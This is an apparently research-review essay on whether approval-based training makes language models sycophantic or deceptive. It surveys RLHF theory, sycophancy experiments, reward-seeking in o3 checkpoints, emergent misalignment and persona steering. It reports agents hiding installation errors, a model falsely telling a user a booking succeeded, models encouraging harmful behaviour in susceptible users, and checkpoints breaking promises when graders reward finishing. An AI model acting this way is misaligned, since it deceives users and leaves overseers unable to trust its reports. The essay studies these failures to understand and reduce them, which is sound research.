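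Let J be the average true value of the system's work, and J_obs the average value that raters assign to it. E⁺ is the average amount by which they overrate the work, counting zero whenever they don't, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underrate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the behaviour with the highest J_obs. If the truly best behaviour doesn't have the highest J_obs, then RLHF's choice has a higher J_obs and a lower J than that behaviour. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for RLHF's choice, so E⁺ must be larger, E⁻ must be smaller, or both, which is the theorem's conclusion. A larger E⁺ is deceptive inflation, which Emmons, one of the paper's authors, compared to a child sweeping things under the furniture. If E⁻ is smaller, the system is giving up real value to make a good impression, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

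Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In an illustration with made-up values, a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failure that the user can see is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. If the installation succeeds half the time, reporting errors is worth 2.5 points on average and hiding them is worth 1.

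After a hidden failure, the rater sees a log that doesn't mention the software, the same log they would see if the agent had never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure values this log at −2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4 points on average, so RLHF favours it over honest reporting. RLHF stops favouring it only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 62.5%.

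Overjustification happens when the rater trusts the agent too little. Suppose an installation always works and normally prints no message. It is worth 10 points, or 8 if the agent also prints a long log that the user would rather not read. If the rater sees no message and is only 50% sure that the agent did the work, the silent installation scores 5 points and the logged one scores 8, so RLHF favours the long log. A rater who is more than 80% sure will prefer the silent installation, but will give the same score to an agent that silently skips the work.

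Lang and colleagues simulated both tasks and found that the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where their theory predicted. They also gave the learning algorithm a correct description of the rater's beliefs. In three of four cases, this led to the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the comparisons contained too little information about how much the rater disliked it.

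The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, since they would then judge its work correctly on average. Deceptive inflation increases approval only because a rater who sees a clean log doesn't know whether an honest agent produced it. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require intent, so it covers an agent that suppresses error messages merely out of habit as well as one that knows the installation failed and means to deceive.

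## Experiments that train models for approval

Raters' preferences affect a model only through training, and a slight or rare preference may have no effect. To find out which preferences do, researchers compare models before and after training on approval, or compare a model's ordinary responses with the ones a reward model scores highest.

### Sycophancy before any ratings

People often cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., Anthropic, 2022) as evidence that RLHF makes models sycophantic. In one of its tests, a user gives a short biography that reveals, for example, conservative or liberal politics, then asks a question on which the two camps disagree. The model counts as sycophantic if it picks the answer such a user would favour. Perez and colleagues tested models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with different amounts of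 RLHF, including none. During RLHF, a reward model trained on human comparisons supplied the approval.

The clearest trend in their graph is that larger models agreed with the user more often. Critics of the usual reading point out that this was true with or without RLHF. At the largest size, the base model was less sycophantic than the RLHF models, but further RLHF did not consistently increase sycophancy. At 22 billion parameters, sycophancy if anything fell with more RLHF. If ratings were steadily promoting an agreeing persona, agreement should have kept rising. One critic concludes that much of this "sycophancy" is accurate prediction, because text with a particular slant usually continues with the same slant.

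The critics read the graph correctly, but a flat line is weaker evidence of no effect when agreement is already common. Doubling the odds of agreement raises the agreement rate from 50% to 67%, but only from 90% to 95%, a change that is easy to miss on a graph.

Sharma and colleagues later presented evidence that reinforcement learning can increase sycophancy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues still considered it somewhat unclear how much of language models' sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining data.

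Sycophancy in a base model weakens the argument that honest personas are much more probable than sycophantic ones before training on ratings. When a prompt reveals the user's belief, personas that agree with the user may already be quite probable. A sycophantic Assistant is therefore poor evidence about the effect of training on ratings unless someone tested the same model before that training.

When a base model agrees with a user, the character it simulates may sincerely share the user's views rather than be a flatterer. For example, someone who replies to a conservative on a web forum is often another conservative. Raters who see one answer to one political question can't tell this person from a flatterer, so training on their approval strengthens both characters. If the user changes sides halfway through a conversation, the flatterer switches too, while the sincere conservative keeps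 defending conservative positions.

Some critics also doubt that this kind of sycophancy reveals a deep problem with RLHF. They think it would mostly disappear if developers told raters to watch for it, showed them a few examples and trained on prompts that tend to produce it. On this view, RLHF fails when raters can't recognise a bad response even with an AI's help.

### When evaluators can't check the answer

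*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had only a few minutes to judge each response. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task.

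Wen and colleagues also trained a coding model of the same size to write Python programs. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. It matched human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another and 0.49 between humans and the full set of tests.

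After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which responses came from the trained model. Training changed their verdicts but barely changed the correctness of the responses in any of the three runs.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
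|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the result. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort.

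The model's wrong answers became harder to catch after training. Before training, when the model argued for a wrong answer, it might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators couldn't easily find mistakes by reading the code and had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being actually correct, it was correct more often and misled people far less often.

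The reading results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

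Under these conditions, an honest answer could almost never win approval. An honest reader who had seen only a tenth of the story would usually say that it doesn't settle the question. But the task required choosing an answer and arguing for it, so training could only favour some bluffs over others.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages to both networks, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, though, so the shortened passages can't be its only cause.

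The repaired experiment shows that approval and correctness can rise together when the answer is available. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people became better at spotting errors. A model that is right 72% of the time might still argue more persuasively for its wrong answers than it did before training.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Real raters do work that way, so this is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the reward model. It is less convincing as a reason to hide it from the model that has to answer, because a developer who wanted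 correct answers would try hard to avoid that.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward for programming was the furthest from human approval, since it came from two automatic tests.

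None of these runs shows that RLHF selected a deceptive persona. For most of the reading questions, the model had no way to determine the correct answer, so it couldn't have been hiding it. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the programs from RLHF. The RLHF model may not represent its wrong programs as wrong, or the method may not transfer between models.

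### Users who reward flattery and users who don't

Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who usually reveal more about themselves to the model than paid evaluators do. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on this kind of feedback, using other language models to play the users and rate the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the best-rated as good and the worst-rated as bad, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process with the updated model.

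The conversations covered harmful temptations, risky decisions, politics and bookings. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a user asks for a table at a rooftop restaurant to celebrate an anniversary. The reservation system returns an error that the user can't see, along with an instruction not to give false information. The trained model congratulates the user and says it has booked the table. In another conversation, a chef who once overdosed on heroin asks about taking a small hit before a critic's visit, and the trained model calls it a great idea.

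The original model almost never gave such replies, but they appeared within a few rounds. Their initial rarity did little to prevent this, probably because each round sampled from the model produced by the previous round. A reply slightly more encouraging than usual could win approval and become normal, which made a bolder reply more likely in the next round. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

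In one series of experiments, only some users would approve of harmful encouragement, and each user's character description contained a hint about whether they would. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

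A persona that flattered everyone wouldn't behave like this. Suppose honest advice wins approval from 90% of resistant users and 10% of susceptible ones, and encouragement does the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, a persona that is always honest wins approval 88.4% of the time, one that encourages everyone wins it 11.6% of the time, and one that tells the two groups apart and adapts to each wins it 90% of the time. If approval selects one persona for all users, it should eliminate the indiscriminate flatterer and favour the persona that adapts. That persona is closer to a deceiver, because it gives good advice whenever the user will approve of it.

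But approval could produce the same policy without any adaptive persona. The user's description is part of the prompt, so training can favour an honest persona for resistant users and an ordinary flatterer for susceptible ones. This would also be much faster. An adaptive persona that starts at odds of 1 to 100 against the honest one needs 257 approvals to overtake it, because it does better with only one user in fifty. Among susceptible users, each approval multiplies the odds of encouragement over honest advice by nine, so a flatterer with the same starting odds overtakes the honest persona at the third approval.

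The 2% result is therefore good evidence that training on approval can make a model's honesty depend on the user, but weak evidence that it selects a single deceptive persona. Researchers could test for such a persona by introducing a new kind of user with unfamiliar preferences. A model with a persona that adapts to its audience should adjust its replies to these users, whereas a model that has only learned to pair certain users with certain replies should not.

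The booking conversations come closer to showing deception, because the error message was in the model's context when it said the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason privately before giving advice. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, though it was often willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. In rare cases it gave openly harmful motives. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its reply, so we can't tell from these passages what the model was aiming at.

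Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Scores often barely moved, even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour. The model that had learned to encourage only the susceptible 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

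Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about reservations and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Users were still less likely to hear about the error, and the filter was less likely to remove these conversations.

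Simulated users rated all of these replies, and the researchers' instructions to them largely determined what won approval. The experiments show how training on such ratings affects a model, not how often real users give them. Harmful behaviour learned in one kind of conversation also appeared consistently in related kinds, and often in quite different ones.

### Selection without training

In all the experiments so far, training changed the model's parameters, so it could have created new behaviour as well as selected existing behaviour. Best-of-N sampling can only select existing behaviour, because it keeps the highest-scoring of N responses from a fixed model.

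Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward tilt predicts the effect of best-of-N selection. They divided prompts containing a user's false belief by whether the reward tilted towards agreement or correction. They measured the tilt on responses from one model and ran best-of-N on another, an instruction-tuned model that had not yet gone through RLHF. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less sycophantic on prompts with a tilt towards correction.

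The effect of best-of-N selection depends heavily on N. If a response scores at least as high as a fraction u of the model's responses, best-of-N multiplies its probability by roughly N · u^(N−1). With N = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median is almost never selected. But best-of-N can only select from the responses the model produces. If the model agrees with a false belief 1% of the time, there is only a 15% chance that any of 16 responses will agree, so no reward model could push agreement above 15%.

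This is the cleanest evidence that approval reweights existing responses in the direction the theory predicts. The prediction was fairly easy to meet, since reward scores both defined the two groups and chose the responses. Best-of-N also treats every prompt separately, so it can't show that approval favours a persona. A single honest persona and a single flatterer would each give the wrong result on one of the two groups.

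Shapira and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with a version that had gone through RLHF, and found the RLHF version more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is a little surprising, because agreement had the higher average reward on only 30–40% of prompts. If training had moved the model towards the higher-reward answer on each prompt separately, and the reward differences were about equally large in both directions, sycophancy should have fallen overall. The differences may have been larger where agreement was favoured, or the highest-scoring responses may have agreed more often than the averages suggest. A habit of agreeing may also have spread from prompts that rewarded it to prompts that didn't. This last explanation matters most for the claim about personas, but the comparison can't distinguish it from the others.

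### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that sincerely tries to help and a model that does whatever its judge rewards behave alike when the judge rewards real help. Researchers can tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the judge while keeping the task the same. Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

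Researchers used four checkpoints saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They then fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version of the documents, the automated grader of the model's code rewards one style of Python loop and users prefer another. In the other version, the preferences are swapped. The difference in loop style between the two fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint shows whether that checkpoint follows the grader or the users.

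The documents had to say that the grader's preference conflicted with someone else's. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and models tended to infer that other authorities shared it. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison on 14 sets of coding tasks, for three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, earlier and later checkpoints differed comparatively little, so the later ones hadn't just become better at learning what the documents said. The shift toward the grader was strong in some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain in others.

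The next experiment applied the same method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. Some copies had read that the grader rewarded finishing the job and the leadership wanted honesty, and others had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
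|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report. The late checkpoint's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so by default it behaved much as if finishing the job was what counted.

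The late checkpoint behaved more like a persona that is honest when honesty is rewarded than like a consistently honest persona or a habitual liar, since neither of those would respond this way to news about the grader. Being honest for the reward is a deceiver's approach, even when the answer is honest. But the grader in this run was not a human rater, and the early checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether training selected this persona from the base model or built it.

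The method isn't perfectly reliable. The researchers tested it on three models that they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the correct authority, but in three of four sets of tasks it scored the model trained to please users as slightly favoring the grader. Changes between checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than any single score. Models trained to cheat on coding tests also moved towards the grader, which suggests that the method measures something real. All the evidence about how the tendency grows over training comes from a single run of o3.

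### Training against sycophancy and deception

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, trained models in the opposite direction, without using human approval. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tested each with about half an hour of training on a small open model. A separate program scored the results on several public benchmarks at once and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

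For sycophancy, the agents tried to stop a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters from giving in to users' false beliefs. For deception, they tried to stop a Gemma model of similar size from making statements under pressure that contradicted its own knowledge. This behavior is close to the definition of a deceiver, much closer than writing a wrong program or making an unsupported argument.

The best methods reduced both failures. They also improved scores on benchmarks that the agents had not seen, and the gains held with larger models. But in two single runs, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's sycophancy score and a perfect one.

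Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. The rules banned agents from using a stronger model's answers. So the original model could already produce the honest answers, and training only had to make them more common. This is also selection, but for holding to the truth under pressure instead of for approval. It supports the view that honest behaviour has substantial weight in these models, and that whether training uses it depends on what is rewarded.

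In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten failures at once, including sycophancy and deception. About 2,400 examples brought its overall alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Evidently, a small amount of data can change a strong model's behavior substantially when the evaluators look directly for the failure.

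A model could in principle learn to score well on benchmarks, just as it could learn to please human raters, without becoming more honest. Testing on unseen benchmarks makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who used one of these methods and then trained the model on user ratings might bring the sycophancy back.

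### More approval, or attention to the judge

Training can make approved behaviour more common without teaching a model anything about its judge. A model tracks its judge only if its behaviour changes when the judge changes and the task stays the same.

| Experiment | What judged the responses | Did approved behaviour increase? | Did behaviour depend on the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Reward model trained on human comparisons | Not consistently with more RLHF | Agreement followed the user's views, even in base models |
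| Wen and colleagues, reading | Reward models that saw no passage | Yes, but honesty had little chance to compete | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two easy tests that stood in for evaluators | Yes | Not tested |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Yes | Yes, as the training had rewarded |
| Shapira and colleagues, best-of-N | Reward model trained on human comparisons | Yes, towards agreement or correction according to the tilt | Not tested |
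| *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* | Automated graders | Not the question | Yes, and more so later in training |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks for honesty and other traits | No approval involved | Not tested |

Two of these experiments found that the model adapted its behaviour to its judge. Williams and colleagues rewarded their model for treating two kinds of user differently, and it learned to do so. The late o3 checkpoint responded to claims about the grader that it had seen only in invented documents, so its behaviour must have depended on a more general idea of what graders reward. The o3 result is stronger evidence for a persona that seeks approval, but that model was trained with automated graders. None of these experiments changed the beliefs of a model trained only on human ratings.

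## Experiments on whether training shifts whole personas

When raters reward a model for praising a weak business plan, its answers about chemistry become more flattering only if the network also learns from that praise what kind of character is answering. Training that adjusted the answers to each prompt separately would leave the chemistry answers unchanged, so any spread must come from how the network generalises. Researchers measure this by training a model on one narrow kind of answer and then asking it about something else.

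### What sort of character would say this?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues predicts that when training reinforces an answer to a prompt, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names probably lived in the 19th century, and the country had 38 states for most of the 1880s.

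The rule also gives different predictions for answers that a rater might like equally well. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could claim not to know them, or it could reply that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

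For flattery, the prediction depends on which other personas might give the approved answer. A flatterer would praise a weak business plan, but so would an optimist or someone who knows little about business. If training on that praise mostly shifts the network toward a persona that knows little about business, its answers about chemistry shouldn't change much.

### From insecure code to villains

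The best-known evidence that training on one kind of answer changes others is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four families of models given the same training, with secure code as a control.

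Written examples differ from ratings, but training on rewards can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance or health. This model also became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written answer, the researchers suspect that training drew on a character the network could already represent. The model's private reasoning sometimes mentioned such a character, for example a "bad boy persona".

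In these runs, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written bad advice, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when training rewards the model's own responses, as RLHF does. This somewhat supports the reply that honest personas start with more weight, although safety training probably changed more than the personas' weights.

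Wang and colleagues looked for a persona inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they shortlisted 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad answers. They tested each by steering, which means adding the feature to the network's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

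In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in four open models. Steering one feature made an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that training strengthens characters the network learned from its pretraining text.

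However, the change in these models looks more like a shift in a blend of related traits than a switch to a single villainous character. Several of the ten features with the strongest effects in GPT-4o concern sarcasm. Models trained on cartoonishly bad advice gave more satirical answers than models trained on subtle errors, and those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single feature.

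### How far the evidence spreads

If bad answers count against the Assistant's character everywhere, good answers should count in its favour, and Wang and colleagues found that they do. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples reached a threshold, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the field. After a model had been fully trained on insecure code, training it on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from its answers to their test questions.

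If raters reward flattery on one prompt in 20 and accuracy on the other 19, most of the evidence favours an honest persona, but the model may still flatter in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that good examples can confine bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, including kinds of misbehaviour that were not in the recipes.

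They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answer as Python text. Coding cues could also bring out misalignment in a model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations.

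Dubiński and colleagues describe these models as having "conditional personas". The bad behavior spreads beyond the training examples, since the training data included neither fishing trips nor questions about making money. But it spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the bad examples. By analogy, a model that learned to flatter people about business plans might also flatter them about their novels and job applications, while still answering chemistry questions accurately. Such a model would be more dangerous than one that treated every prompt separately, but it would still answer most questions with its honest persona.

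### Whether flattery spreads in the same way

The evidence that models learn flattery as part of a whole persona is weaker than the evidence for villainy. Villains are common in fiction and easier to recognise than flatterers.

Some of that evidence comes from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. According to Marks and colleagues, the traits included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model more sycophantic. Training on sycophantic data had the same effect, as did putting sycophantic instructions or examples in the prompt, and all three moved the model's activity in the same direction.

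This last result bears on whether training resembles conditioning. A prompt that describes a flatterer makes a flattering reply more likely without changing the network's parameters, which is conditioning in the ordinary sense. If fine-tuning moves the same internal quantity, we can reasonably call it conditioning too. The result also means that a network can represent sycophancy as a general trait, separate from any particular opinion. But training on examples of sycophancy differs from training on human ratings, so we can't infer from the persona vectors how far ordinary ratings would move a model towards flattery.

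Changing a model's character without any training can also change its sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports tests of 13 open models instructed to play more or less agreeable people. In many of the models, the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, though a few models showed no effect or the reverse. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports steering models towards critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these roles worked 68% as well as a vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy in a Gemma model, and 98% as well in a Qwen model. The researchers hadn't used any examples of sycophancy to find the roles, so the reduction must have come from the roles themselves.

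*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate internal directions for agreeing with users who are wrong, agreeing with users who are right, and praising users. Researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without disrupting the others. A developer who trained away false agreement might therefore be left with an assistant that corrects users' factual errors but still overpraises their work. Training may still increase all three behaviours together, so the result doesn't rule out a flatterer persona, but an increase in one is not enough to infer an increase in the others.

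Training a model to be sycophantic doesn't seem to make it malicious either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on sycophantic answers raised other kinds of misalignment by less than five percentage points. The prediction rule would lead us to expect this, since many people who flatter their boss don't want to harm anyone. However, three of the four models tested became significantly better at recognising that they were being evaluated, and the fourth showed a weaker effect in the same direction. A model can recognise an evaluation without being deceptive, although a deceptive model would need that ability.

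### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) give the clearest evidence that a likeable trait can bring sycophancy with it. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the warmer replies.

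The warm models' error rate on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to nearly 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

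Fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the changes in error rate ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13. The warm replies were shorter, but that didn't explain the difference in error rates, which was still 7 points after adjusting for length.

In these models, a kinder doctor was also wrong more often, whereas exact conditioning on a preference for a sympathetic tone might only have made the honest doctor kinder. If raters like warmth, as most probably do, training on their ratings could make a model less accurate even if no rater ever preferred a false answer to a true one.

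The study doesn't show where the link between warmth and error came from. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind in conversation, so a model that learned from such text would expect warm people to do the same. They also suggest that human raters had already rewarded warmth over correctness. Both explanations remain possible because all five models had been fine-tuned before the experiment. Only the first would make the link part of the base model's personas. One could test this by giving a base model the same warm and cold training.

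### The Assistant's neighbours

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied which characters a model's Assistant resembles. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The biggest difference among the roles was between fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, and professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary Assistant was close to the professional extreme. The researchers call the direction from the average role to the Assistant the Assistant Axis.

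Fine-tuning doesn't create the axis. The researchers extracted it from two fine-tuned models and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The steered base models more often completed the sentence "My job is to" as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. This is good evidence that the Assistant draws on human characters the network learned in pretraining, which must be true if training selects personas.

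The Assistant axis is weaker evidence that the selected character is honest. Steering towards the Assistant also made the base models describe themselves as friendly and kind. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, the traits near the Assistant end of the axis included transparency. The traits closest to Llama's Assistant included being diplomatic and supportive, which could describe an honest adviser or a flatterer. Therapists and consultants know a lot and mean well, but they depend on clients who can leave. The axis doesn't show how often they tell those clients something unwelcome.

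A model's position on the axis also shifts during a conversation. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or editing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved so far from its usual character that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. When they kept a model's internal activity from falling below its usual range on the axis, it gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to change its persona, and its scores on their tests of ability did not drop.

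Even if training selects an honest persona, the drift is still a problem. Ratings of coding help and factual answers may strengthen an honest Assistant, but the model may respond as a different character when a user is in distress, which is also when reassurance is probably most welcome.

### Giving the base model better examples

If honest personas start with more weight, as the reply claims, developers can change the outcome by changing the base model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations.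 The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test presented 4,174 situations, each with a good option and a tempting bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option when told to act as an AI assistant.

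| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The web's portrayal of AI makes a base model's assistant worse, and adding good stories about AI helps more than removing bad examples. The improvement carried over to new situations, which suggests the model learned something about how AI assistants behave in general. Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit.

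Most of the head start remained after fine-tuning on example conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Its odds of behaving well were about eight times the other model's before fine-tuning and five times after, so fine-tuning multiplied those odds by a larger factor in the model trained on ordinary text.

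This is the best evidence for the honest-prior reply, because it shows that changes in a base model's expectations can outlast later training. But nothing in that later training was meant to reward bad choices, so the experiment didn't test whether the change would survive training that did. If a flatterer had the 19% advantage in approval from the earlier example, only about 12 approvals would cancel an eightfold improvement in the starting odds. Also, most of the situations concerned power, deception or shutdown, and sycophancy was only one of several topics.

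Tice and colleagues report that the good stories failed to protect models when training pushed the other way, toward emergent misalignment. They also found that, after fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. This doesn't fit a simple account in which fine-tuning reweights the model's priors, because the model that started out worse should then have stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on made that behaviour easier for later training to target. They tested small models on two-option questions and used no reinforcement learning.

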